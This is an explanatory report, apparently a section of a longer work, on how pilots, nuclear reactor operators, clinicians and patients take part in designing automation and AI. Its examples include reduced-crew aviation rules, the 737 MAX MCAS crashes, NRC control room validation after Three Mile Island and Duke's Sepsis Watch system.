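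McLucas and colleagues noticed that pilots tended to trust the crew size they were used to. Only those who flew in crews of three doubted that two were as safe. So each group's opinion was a poor guide to the other arrangement, and opposition to two-person crews was likely to fade as more pilots flew in them.

### The dispute over a single pilot

The current dispute concerns two ways of using fewer pilots, both defined in *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025). In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots fly the aircraft together, but during cruise one rests while the other is alone at the controls. In single-pilot operations, the aircraft carries only one pilot.

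Airlines now put extra pilots on very long flights so that two can always be at the controls. If one pilot were enough in cruise, a crew of two could fly for longer, and the airline would save the cost of the extra pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gave possible gains in safety and efficiency, along with the industry's needs, as its reasons for studying the idea. Supporters can also note that automation replaced the navigator, the radio operator and the flight engineer without making flying more dangerous.

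Pilots' unions reply that the second pilot does a different job from those specialists, because the second pilot watches the first for mistakes and can take over within seconds. ALPA stresses how closely two people sitting side by side can coordinate, even by nods and gestures. The manufacturers made much the same argument in 1981 for a crew of two over a crew of three. A European Cockpit Association position paper objects that the real purpose of resting one pilot at a time is to extend the limits on flying hours.

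Figures on pilot illness support the unions' case. The 1981 task force counted 59 pilots and flight engineers who became incapacitated in flight on American airlines over ten years, and it knew of no such case that had led to a fatal accident. But at least one other person was always in the cockpit. If the other pilot is asleep in a bunk, somebody or something has to notice the problem and wake that pilot, and people are slow and confused for a while after waking.

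EASA commissioned a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study both proposals. The researchers assessed the risks, ran experiments on flights with and without failures, and examined fatigue, boredom, grogginess after sleep, toilet breaks and ways to detect an incapacitated pilot. African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reports their June 2025 conclusion that letting one pilot rest during cruise could not currently be shown to be as safe as normal operations. According to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), today's cockpits could not adequately compensate for incapacitation, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking.

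In a statement carried by Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the international pilots' federation called this a validation of its concerns but "not a final verdict". That caution is fair, because failing to demonstrate equal safety does not show how much more dangerous the new arrangement would be, or whether better equipment could make up the difference.

European airliners still need two pilots, and EASA has paused its work on rules for reduced crews. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that the agency first wants cockpits that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, recognise security threats and provide automatic backups. AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) describes the pause as temporary and says Airbus will probably continue its research.

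The outcome of both disputes depended partly on which side had the burden of proof. In 1981 the FAA believed that it had to certify any aircraft that met its minimum standards, so the unions had to show that a third person was necessary. European law requires two pilots, so the industry has to show that one is enough. Neither the unions nor the industry could produce conclusive evidence, and the existing rules stayed in place in both cases.

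### The Boeing 737 MAX

Both of those disputes were public, but Boeing gave pilots of the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, a new task that almost none of them knew about.

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down if a sensor indicated the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing assumed that if the software activated wrongly, pilots would recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser, a fault for which they had already memorised a procedure, and begin to counter it within about four seconds. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

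In a September 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without their command. It had not reproduced the sensor failure, which also shook the control column and set off warnings about speed and altitude. The pilots in the accidents had to find the cause amid all of these, and they did not respond as Boeing had expected. Indonesia's investigators reached a similar conclusion about the Lion Air crash, although they noted that Boeing's assumption had been consistent with the industry's guidelines.

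Boeing had an internal warning in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by a House of Representatives committee. On the day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew met the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit. One flight is weak evidence of how many pilots an airliner needs, but it suggests that the fault was hard for two people to diagnose.

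Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. Until the FAA has decided how much training pilots will need, manufacturers may not promise airlines that only a certain amount will be required. Once the FAA has issued related regulations, manufacturers must also base their assumptions about pilots' response times on tests, analysis or similar evidence, and take account of what human factors experts generally accept.

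Under the act, new airliners without a modern system for ranking cockpit alerts had to be certified by December 2022. Congress later exempted the remaining versions of the MAX, on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements. Before the MAX returned to service, regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and Europe had tested its revised procedures with airline crews of varied experience, much as ALPA had wanted in 1980.

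### EASA's levels of AI

AI will require more assumptions of this kind, since someone has to decide what the pilot should notice and when they should step in. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) sorts aviation AI into four levels by how the system and its user share the work. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Level | How the work is shared | Example |
|---|---|---|
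| 0: Information automation | AI gathers and analyses information with no direct user and no link to a decision | Software that sorts recorded flight data |
| 1: Assistance | AI helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | An assistant that suggests another airport, while the crew chooses |
| 2: Human-AI teaming | AI cooperates with people and makes some decisions or acts under their oversight | An assistant that changes the route while a pilot supervises |
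| 3: Advanced automation | AI operates with little or no human intervention at the time | A drone with a person far away, or nobody, watching it |

The HAIKU prototypes described earlier, such as the assistant for a startled pilot, fall around the middle of this scale. Between assistance and teaming, the pilot's role changes from approving suggestions to vetoing actions in time, as in the storm example. EASA acknowledges that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. It advises regulators to ask whether the expected human role is realistic when things go wrong, and who remains responsible under advanced automation. The first question might have exposed the problem with MCAS if somebody had tested the answer.

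In June, EASA (2026) released for consultation draft guidance on advanced automation, which covers operations in which the person is remote or absent. The draft is technical guidance and does not permit an airline to fly passengers without pilots, so it need not conflict with the agency's decision on single pilots. EASA can work out what evidence it would need for such a system long before it accepts one.

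The rules are at an early stage. On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it covers levels 1 and 2 and was open for comment for three months. Bailey's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) says a further proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the regulations for particular parts of aviation. In September 2026 EASA was still describing NPA 2025-07 as a proposal.

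Commenters used an online tool and were not limited to European companies. EASA staff invited an Asia-Pacific audience to help shape the rules, and Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* (2026) urged training organisations to respond before the February deadline. The separate draft on advanced automation was open for ten weeks, until 12 August 2026.

EASA did not say in its September paper which comments changed either text. It does publish its responses to comments in other rulemakings. In July 2026, for example, it issued a comment-response document with its opinion on air traffic management rules. A similar document for the AI proposal would let pilots' unions check whether EASA accepted their points, and let everyone else see what manufacturers asked for.

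### A task force, a study and a rulemaking compared

| | 1981 task force | EASA's study of reduced crews | EASA's AI rulemaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is heard | Parties that asked to testify, and anyone who wrote in | Invited associations, regulators and manufacturers | Anyone who sends comments |
| Who decides | Three experts advised the president, and the FAA kept its legal powers | The researchers reported, and EASA decided what to do next | EASA writes the specifications, and the European Commission adopts binding regulations |
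| How open the evidence is | Public hearings, submissions open to inspection except for trade secrets, a reasoned report | Published reports and minutes, but closed meetings | A public proposal, normally followed by published responses |

The commissioned study was the best of the three at producing new evidence, because its researchers could run experiments on fatigue and failures instead of relying on old accident records. It was also the most closed, with a consultation group that Ferraiuolo describes as meeting online three times, for three hours each, with eight to eleven outside experts. European and international pilots' associations attended every workshop, but the air traffic controllers' federation came only to the first. Its absence from the other two was a loss, because controllers would have to deal with an aircraft whose only waking pilot had stopped answering.

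EASA considered the subject sensitive and restricted publicity. It asked the project to stop updating its website and decided that the project should not appear at public conferences. The public event planned for the end of the project became a restricted event with 28 participants. These restrictions may have allowed franker discussion, but they also made it harder for outside researchers to challenge the work before it was finished. EASA did publish the results, which went against the industry's proposal, so there is little sign that secrecy favoured the manufacturers.

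A public rulemaking is open to far more people, but not all of them have the means to take part equally. A manufacturer can pay specialists to review detailed specifications line by line, while a pilot would have to do this between flights. EASA's list of affected stakeholders for its AI rules begins with national authorities and companies that hold design and production approvals. Written comments also give participants no chance to question each other. At the 1981 hearings, ALPA could hear Boeing's case and answer it two weeks later, in front of the people who would write the report.

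None of the three procedures gave pilots a vote. ALPA had more influence in 1981 than a typical commenter has today, but largely because it could ground aircraft. All three procedures also depend on someone outside the company knowing there is an issue to raise. Pilots could not have testified about or commented on the four-second assumption in the 737 MAX, because Boeing had not told them about the software.

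## How do nuclear plants bring operators into control room design?

Nuclear operators take part in control room design mostly by describing their work and trying out new designs in simulators. In the United States, they do so within a review process that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed after an accident in which the control room misled its operators.

### What the operators at Three Mile Island could see

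On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to release rising pressure in the cooling system but failed to close, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours.

The control panel had a light for this valve. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island*, published later that year, the light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators thought it meant the valve had closed, and they did not act on other instrument readings that indicated a leak. The emergency procedure did not mention that the leak would continue until someone closed a backup valve on the same line.

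More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Somebody had also left valves closed on both lines that carried emergency water to the steam generators. The panel had a light for each valve, but a maintenance tag covered one of them, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The crew took eight minutes to discover the problem and open the valves.

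The operators believed that the cooling system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted. Some investigators blamed the accident on operator error. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but said this did not address the fundamental causes, including what had confused the operators.

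The same kind of valve had already stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the crew also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors asked it to send operators clearer instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

In the 1980s the NRC required existing plants to review their control rooms for faults of this kind. It requires new plants to have a control room that reflects "state-of-the-art human factors principles", an indication of whether relief valves are actually open or closed, and an automatic warning when someone has bypassed a safety system.

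### The review, step by step

The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, usually called NUREG-0711, tells the agency's staff how to check whether a company has met these rules. The first version appeared in 1994 and the third revision in 2012. The table follows the model's main steps.

| Step | What operators contribute | What the regulator examines |
|---|---|---|
| Operating experience | Interviews about failures, alarms, displays and staffing at similar plants | Whether the company found past problems and explained how the new design avoids them |
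| Functional analysis and allocation | Experience that can justify keeping or changing an earlier division of work | The reason for each allocation, and whether all of a person's functions fit together |
| Task analysis | Estimates of how long tasks take, and their own workarounds | Whether people will have the information, controls and time that each task needs |
| Staffing | Accounts of shortages and heavy workloads | The number and qualifications of staff for normal work, maintenance and emergencies |
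| Interface and procedure design | Reactions and performance in early tests | The design rules, the displays themselves, and whether procedures are accurate and easy to use |
| Validation | Full crews that handle scenarios in a simulator | The scenarios, participants, measures, pass marks and corrections |
| Monitoring in use | Their performance over the years | Whether the company would notice a decline |

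The operators' role is clearest in the first step. The NRC lists topics that the interviews must cover, such as starting the reactor, losing the display screens, losing all water supply to the steam generators, and shutting down from outside the control room. If engineers had interviewed the Davis-Besse crew this way after their accident, they could have learned about the misleading water level more than a year before it contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

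By contrast, the criteria for dividing work between people and automation do not require operators to take part, though the design team is supposed to include someone with experience of running a plant. The reasoning resembles the Fitts list. For example, if a pump failure needs a response within seconds, the designers should probably automate that response. They should give people the functions that require judgment, and may also give them others just to keep them alert and informed. The company then has to check that people can manage all their functions together.

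When a company changes an existing plant, the NRC wants it to involve plant staff in setting the requirements and judging the results. Operators of an existing plant therefore have a stronger claim to take part than those of a new one, perhaps because a new plant's operators have not been hired yet. Designers of a new reactor have to use operators from older plants, who may know little about its technology.

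Task analysis can bring out knowledge that operators might not think to mention in an interview. The NRC suggests looking for notes and other memory aids operators have added to a control panel, since these show that the panel does not fully meet their needs. It also considers a digital replacement faulty if it lacks something operators used the old system for, even if the designers never intended that use. The NRC's criteria therefore account for the difference between work as described and work as done, which is rare for a regulator.

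A staffing plan that counts only the people needed at the controls could leave the control room short-staffed during an emergency. A reactor operator may also belong to the plant's fire brigade, and someone has to talk to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The NRC mostly reviews documents at each step. A company can submit either its results or a detailed plan for getting them, and the NRC prefers to see the plan first, while changes are still easy. It can approve a reactor design based on plans for unfinished human factors work, as long as later inspections and tests confirm that the company followed them. The NRC may therefore accept a company's method for consulting operators before the company has consulted any.

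Under the model, the company's own human factors team should also have the authority, similar to a hold point, to stop the installation or use of equipment until a known deficiency is dealt with. It is hard to tell from the outside whether a team would use this authority against its employer's schedule. The model is guidance for the NRC's reviewers, not law, and nearly all its criteria are worded as things the applicant "should" do.

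### Trying out new displays with working crews

Many American reactors still have control rooms full of 1970s dials and switches, which their owners replace a few at a time. A crew may then have to use an old panel for one part of a task and a new screen for another. The NRC warns that these in-between stages are especially prone to error unless the company analyses them and trains people for them.

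Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has held workshops on such upgrades with operators from American plants. The lab has a full-size simulator made of large touchscreens, which can show a plant's existing panels with a new digital display among them. Operators can try the display as a rough prototype and return to test later versions. Nuclear projects have traditionally left much of this testing until the end, when the company has already ordered the equipment and changes are expensive.

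In 2008, Catherine Burns and her colleagues reported an experiment at the Halden research programme in Norway that gives a better idea of what crews can reveal. They compared three kinds of display in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant. The first was traditional, and the second was a more advanced design based on users' needs. The third was "ecological": it showed the physical relationships in the plant, such as the balance between the water entering a tank and the water leaving it. Licensed operators used all three to handle realistic faults, only some of which had a written procedure. The researchers used two measures of how well the operators understood what was happening.

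On both measures, the ecological displays helped when operators had no procedure to follow, mainly while they were detecting the problem, but made no clear difference when they had one. This is a reason for designers to add such displays for unfamiliar faults, and not to expect much from them in emergencies that procedures cover. If the researchers had tested only familiar accidents, they might have concluded that the displays were useless. The study tested an idea rather than a particular plant's upgrade, so it cannot show how a real project would have changed its screens.

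### Integrated system validation

Near the end of a project, the company has to show that the equipment, software, procedures and people work together. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997), written for the NRC, describes a method for doing this. Full crews handle normal operations and accidents in a simulator that closely matches the finished control room, including its lighting and noise. The company then compares the crews' performance with criteria it set beforehand.

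The NRC expects to see detailed scenarios and the measures that will decide whether the design passes, and it does not accept a promise to work them out later. Some measures concern the plant, such as whether the core stayed covered with water. Others concern the crew's actions, errors, workload and understanding of the situation. A pass mark can come from an engineering calculation, from performance in an existing control room or from expert judgment, which leaves the most room for a lenient standard.

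Suppose an engineering analysis shows that a leak must be stopped within 20 minutes. The company writes that limit down before the test. A crew that takes 23 minutes fails, even if everyone liked the screens, and the company has to resolve the problem before it can accept the design. Boeing never ran a test like this on its assumption about how pilots would react to MCAS.

A company could make almost any design pass by choosing easy test scenarios. The NRC warns against picking mostly scenarios that end well, are simple to run on the simulator, or are "textbook" accidents that fit the procedures well. The set should include sudden jumps in workload after a quiet period, night work, bad lighting, and situations where mistakes are likely, to see whether the crew can recover. Test staff play the people operators would telephone, and follow a script so that every crew gets the same help.

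The people who run the validation must never have belonged to the design team, so that designers don't evaluate their own work. The evaluators may work for the same company as the designers, though, and that company still wants the plant to open on time. The NRC also worries that evaluators may inadvertently reveal what they hope to see, and that operators may try harder because they are being watched or slant their answers towards the result they want.

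**Choice of crews.** Participants should be licensed operators of varied age and experience. The company should not choose crews known for good performance, members of the design organisation or anyone who took part in earlier evaluations. The last exclusion is sensible because operators who helped shape a display know it unusually well and may want it to succeed, but it conflicts with participatory design at a small plant. If two of a control room's six crews attended workshops and a third helped with the trial run of the test, only three are left for the validation.

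Even six crews are a small sample. If every crew has the same chance of failing a scenario and six crews all pass it, that chance could still be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level. With three crews, it could be as high as 63%. To show that the chance was below 5%, a plant would need 59 crews that all passed, which is more crews than any plant has.

The evidence is somewhat stronger than these figures suggest, because a test also shows how long each crew took. If all six crews stopped the leak in 8 to 11 minutes, a failure to stop it within 20 minutes would seem much less likely than if they had taken 17 to 19. The NRC therefore asks companies to allow a margin for the greater variation of real life. It also asks them to record the limits of the test, for example that a crew in a simulator feels no pressure to keep producing electricity. Six good runs are decent evidence that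 a design is workable, but they cannot show how often crews will fail in a rare accident.

The NRC doesn't expect a plant to repeat the whole validation periodically after a successful test. The plant monitors its operators' performance instead and checks that later changes have not made it worse.

### What changes with AI

No standard specifically covers an AI system that advises reactor operators. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), discusses this case. The regulators suggest that the plant start with existing standards for control rooms and software, identify where they do not fit, and then manage the remaining risks. For example, a simple conventional system might restrict the AI's outputs to a safe range. In some cases the simpler system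 may be all the plant needs. The paper is explicitly neither a requirement nor guidance, and approval by one regulator would not bind the others.

AI makes it harder for operators to know what their instruments mean. The light at Three Mile Island was misleading, but an operator could have learned what it was wired to. CNSC, ONR and NRC point out that reactor operators can memorise logic circuits and usually notice when one misbehaves, while many AI systems give little sign of how they reached an answer. Operators might then second-guess everything the system recommends, or come to trust it so completely that they stop checking and no longer provide a backup.

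The regulators therefore want developers to work out how a person or the AI will recognise that someone has to intervene, how control passes between them and when the AI can have it back. Operators would have a lot to say about this, for example that a handover that takes 30 seconds on a quiet afternoon may be impossible with 100 alarms sounding. Yet the paper's section on human and organisational factors does not say that operators should help answer these questions. Bach and colleagues, who reviewed research across safety-critical industries, recommend involving users throughout an AI system's life, especially during development.

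Validation also provides weaker evidence with AI in the control room. According to CNSC, ONR and NRC, most AI systems are so complex that testing alone cannot give significant assurance of their safety, and nobody has a method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail. An AI system may also perform differently in the real plant than in a test environment. A crew could pass in the simulator with good advice from an AI, then get worse advice in the plant when the AI reads worn sensors.

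For a fair test, the scenarios would need to include bad advice from the AI, given both before and after the crew forms its own diagnosis. Bach and colleagues list the order in which people receive information among the causes of excessive reliance on AI. A crew that hears a wrong diagnosis first may handle the accident quite differently from one that hears it later.

An AI system that keeps learning poses a further problem because, as the regulators note, earlier confirmation of its performance can quickly become obsolete. The existing review model assumes that a validated control room stays much the same until somebody modifies it. A plant could preserve that assumption by freezing the AI's behaviour between updates and treating every update as a plant modification, with a new validation if it could change what operators do. Updates would then be slow and expensive, and a plant might delay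 one that corrects a known fault.

AI used outside the control room can also affect operators. In one of the joint paper's examples, an AI system analyses maintenance records and recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, each time shutting down the reactor and putting demands on its safety systems. Reactor operators would have to deal with the results of what looked like a maintenance decision. A company that invited only the AI's direct users to its workshops would leave these operators out.

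Regulators and researchers are still at an early stage with these questions. The NRC's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* records a meeting on how the agency's existing rules apply to AI, which anyone could attend in person or online. *Function Allocation* (2025), from Idaho National Laboratory, presents only the first findings of a literature review meant to find methods that give designers more than a description of what people and automation will do. The three regulators acknowledge that the industry has little experience of AI in safety applications, so any claim about how well crews would work with it in an emergency is mostly a prediction.

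### Who keeps the decision

Operators' knowledge has a firmer place in this process than in most of the projects described so far, because a company that ignores it may have trouble getting its design approved. But the review model does not require the operators' agreement. After a validation, the company decides which faults to correct. It must correct those that directly affect safety, but it may leave some of the others if it can justify that in writing. The NRC then judges whether the company's reasons and corrections are acceptable. An operator who considers a fault serious has no formal right in this process to have the decision reopened. By contrast, municipalities in Finland and Sweden have been able to refuse to host a nuclear waste repository.

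One reason to leave the decision with the company and the regulator is that the company holds the licence and answers for the plant. Another is that people living nearby might not want its operators to be able to trade safety for convenience. Yet a licensed senior operator has no vote on the design of the panel that would show an emergency, even though American rules allow that operator to approve a departure from the plant's licence conditions in an emergency if public safety requires it.

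## How do clinicians and patients shape the role of medical AI?

Clinicians shape medical AI by testing designs and, in some hospitals, by helping to decide how staff will use the tools. Patients have less influence, mostly through committees that advise a regulator. Manufacturers, regulators and hospital managers make nearly all the binding decisions.

### Testing a medical device with its users

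The international standard IEC 62366-1 sets out how manufacturers of medical devices should do usability engineering, also called human factors engineering. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, recognises the standard and published its own guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, in 2016. Both focus mainly on use errors. A use error is something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a result the manufacturer did not intend or the user did not expect, whether or not the user is to blame.

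Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids into a patient's body at a set rate, show why the design of medical devices matters. The FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving them between 2005 and 2009, and concluded that many of the problems came from poor design, including confusing screens.

Suppose a manufacturer is developing a new pump. It first identifies who will use it and where. Users might include an intensive care nurse with six pumps at one bed, a ward nurse working in dim light at 3 a.m. and a patient at home. Then the manufacturer looks for use errors that could cause harm. A nurse who means to enter 5.5 millilitres an hour might miss the decimal point and enter 55, which would deliver the drug ten times too fast.

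The manufacturer then changes the design, such as by making the decimal point easier to see and having the pump reject any rate above the drug's limit. A safer design takes priority over a warning label or more training under both the standard and the guidance. Small tests during development show whether the change works or creates a new problem, such as nurses in a hurry getting around the limit by choosing a different drug from the menu.

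Finally, representative users program the finished pump in realistic conditions, with interruptions and without help. The FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. A test with 15 nurses has a 79% chance of exposing an error that one nurse in ten would make, but only a 14% chance of exposing one that one nurse in a hundred would make, by the formula used earlier for usability tests. The FDA does not set a pass mark, but the manufacturer has to investigate why each serious error happened and show that it has reduced the remaining risk as far as it reasonably can.

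The nurses in such a test can affect the keys and screens, but the hospital decides whether to buy the pump, how many pumps one nurse looks after and who may override a limit. The same applies to AI. A manufacturer could prove that nurses understand its sepsis alert perfectly, and a hospital could still require a blood test after every alert. (A manufacturer that later updates an approved device faces further rules.)

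Some hospital AI is not regulated as a medical device. Duke University's hospital built its own sepsis system, Sepsis Watch, and the developers worked with regulatory officials to make sure it counted as decision support, not as a diagnostic device. The hospital therefore had to work out for itself how to involve staff.

### Who designed Sepsis Watch

In October 2015, a group of frontline clinicians at Duke proposed the project that became Sepsis Watch, according to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020). Senior leaders approved it, and the system went live in the emergency department on 5 November 2018. Every hour, it estimates how likely each adult patient is to develop sepsis within the next four hours.

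The clinicians also changed the project's purpose. They thought staff usually recognised sepsis but often failed to complete the treatment, which can take dozens of steps over six hours. Duke's records support this view. Among patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department before the launch, 90% had blood cultures taken within three hours, but only 62% received antibiotics in that time, and only 51% received both of these and a lactate test. The team therefore designed much of the software to track unfinished treatment. The clinicians had more influence than participants did in most of the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed.

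Data scientists, statisticians, physicians, nurses and IT leaders designed the workflow and the model together. They decided to send the alerts to rapid response nurses, who are critical care nurses that help any patient in the hospital whose condition suddenly worsens. An earlier warning system had sent pop-ups directly to the staff treating the patient. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) report in *The Human Body is a Black Box* that the earlier system produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some high-risk patients, and that staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. The clinicians wanted someone to screen the new alerts first. Rapid response nurses knew sepsis well, and research had linked teams like theirs to faster treatment.

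Who receives an alert can affect safety. *Organising new technologies* describes two hospitals that used the same algorithm to detect kidney injury. One sent the results straight to the wards, while the other sent them to specialist nurses who could recognise a wrong diagnosis.

Two rapid response nurses helped design Sepsis Watch and reviewed several versions of its screens. After the team decided to start in the emergency department, two emergency physicians and the department's nursing director joined. Before the launch, nursing leaders from across the hospital worked with the team for a month on training, staffing and the final workflow. The project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees, and few hospitals could spare that much time for a single alert.

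### What the nurses could decide, and the work nobody planned

On each shift, one rapid response nurse monitored the whole emergency department on a tablet, usually from another part of the hospital, alongside her other duties. She had to phone the physician in charge about every patient the system marked as septic or at high risk. She could not diagnose or treat sepsis herself, and the physician had to agree before a patient went onto the treatment list.

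These rules were clearer than those at Melissa Beebe's hospital, where Beebe, a nurse, disagreed with management about who could cancel a test. Under these rules, the physician decided on treatment and was responsible for it, but some physicians still asked the nurses whether they could be sued if they chose not to treat a patient who then developed sepsis. The nurses also had no authority to skip a call they thought was pointless.

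Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians a few months after the launch. The nurses had taken on much work that the designers had not planned. Before calling a physician, they read the patient's chart so they could answer questions and show they had done more than look at a score. They grouped several patients into one call, avoided calling around shift changes and asked whether it was a good time to talk. Most had no working relationship with the physicians they were interrupting.

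Sepsis Watch does not give reasons for its scores. Duke's clinical leaders had accepted a less explainable model in return for better predictions, a trade-off that researchers have also put to citizens' juries. The leaders argued that physicians could act without knowing what had raised a score, because sepsis has many causes but much the same treatment. But physicians sometimes asked why a patient's score was high, and the nurses who called them had to deal with the question without being able to answer it.

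Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call this extra effort "repair work" because it restores the relationships and routines that a new system disrupts, which must happen before the system can be useful. At Duke, nurses did most of this work, including the emotional work of persuading physicians without seeming to challenge them. Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue such work, and HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through* reports that it also took a toll on the nurses' well-being. Several nurses whom Sandhu and colleagues interviewed were nonetheless proud of the new role and enjoyed the detective work.

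The phone calls also had a drawback for patients, because nurses sometimes waited for more information to appear in the chart before calling, which used up some of the time that the early warning was supposed to gain. Physicians still preferred calls to pop-ups because calls got their attention, but they described the calls as interruptions, especially when they learned nothing new. One said that whenever he ordered blood cultures, Sepsis Watch would flag the patient within the hour. This is plausible, because the model's inputs include tests and treatments that physicians order once they suspect an infection.

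The hospital changed the system in response to such complaints. Nurses no longer had to call about a patient if the physician had already ruled out sepsis or begun treatment. Nurses had been keeping notes on a paper form, so a second version of the software gave them more room for comments and showed which treatments a physician had ordered. Frontline staff could suggest changes at meetings or through a short survey, but a committee of nursing, medical, administrative and technical leaders had to approve them.

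The developers were less open about Sepsis Watch being AI. They called it a "tool" and avoided the term "artificial intelligence" in all their communications and presentations, partly out of concern for physicians' authority over patient care. This may have made the discussions calmer, but staff need to know what kind of system they are discussing to give informed advice about its role. Both nurses and physicians told Sandhu and colleagues that they did not know enough about the model to judge it.

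The evidence on Duke comes from people close to the project. Department leaders invited the 15 interviewees, four of whom had helped develop Sepsis Watch. Elish had separate funding for her research, but she also co-wrote both of the developers' papers. The accounts are candid about the nurses' extra work, which is reassuring, though a dissatisfied nurse might have told an outsider more.

### Did Sepsis Watch help patients?

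The published studies show that a hospital could fit such a system into its daily work, but not that it saved lives. The developers' 2020 paper presents no data on clinical results. The developers had registered a trial comparing patients before and after the launch, with completion of the recommended treatment as the main outcome and deaths as a secondary one. They had also discussed switching the system off if it failed to meet its targets.

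The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which built the system, says on its website that Duke has doubled its compliance with the three-hour treatment standard since the launch. The institute must have used a different measure or starting point from the 51% in the 2020 paper, because doubling 51% would give more than 100%. A later review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, also credits Sepsis Watch with improving treatment, but the percentages it quotes are from before the launch. The review also reports a test of the model on records from four emergency departments in another health system. That test can measure how well the model predicts sepsis, but not whether patients do better when nurses use it.

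Even a real rise in compliance would be weak evidence of fewer deaths. Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, studied 117,510 patients at 114 American hospitals before and after the government began requiring hospitals to report compliance with this sepsis standard. Lactate testing rose immediately, but the combined rate of deaths in hospital and discharges to hospice did not change. According to CIDRAP's *Study finds no link between CMS sepsis bundle, fewer deaths*, a later review of 17 observational studies also found no clear benefit.

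*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports better results for a different sepsis model. Deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments introduced it. Nurses reported telling the physician about the alert in about 55% of cases, and patients in those cases got antibiotics sooner. The study compared periods before and after the launch, so other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the fall in deaths. Neither this study nor the Duke papers compared a system that staff helped design with one designed without them, so they cannot show how much staff participation contributed.

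Patients had no direct part in designing Sepsis Watch, as far as the developers' papers show. Sendak and colleagues say an ethics board and the emergency clinicians represented patients' interests. Delgado and colleagues call such stand-ins "proxies for participation" and found them common in AI projects that were short of time or money. An ethics board can protect patients from a badly run study, but it may not know how many needless blood tests patients would accept for an earlier diagnosis.

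### Patients on the FDA's committees

American patients have a more direct voice at the FDA. The FDA's *CDRH Patient Engagement Advisory Committee* describes the agency's only advisory committee made up entirely of patients, caregivers and people who represent them. The committee advises on general matters such as guidance, the design of clinical studies and how to explain a device's risks.

An FDA advisory committee discussed AI in medical devices at a public online meeting on 22 October 2020. The agency asked it about the data used to train the software, the information patients should receive about a device, and what affects their trust in it. Jercich reports in *FDA highlights the need to address bias in AI* that speakers stressed the need to train algorithms on data from diverse patients. For example, a sepsis model trained mostly on older white patients might miss signs of the condition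 in other patients.

These questions gave patients a say about the quality of AI devices, but little say about their role. None of the three was about whether software should be able to order a test, or who should be able to overrule it. Patients could raise these issues themselves, but the FDA had set the agenda.

The FDA decides whether to follow the committee's recommendations. In January 2021 the agency cited the meeting in its action plan for AI software and promised a public workshop on how manufacturers could make their devices more transparent to users. It held the workshop that October. The FDA also publishes a list of actions it has taken in response to the committee, so outsiders can at least check whether it acted on the advice.

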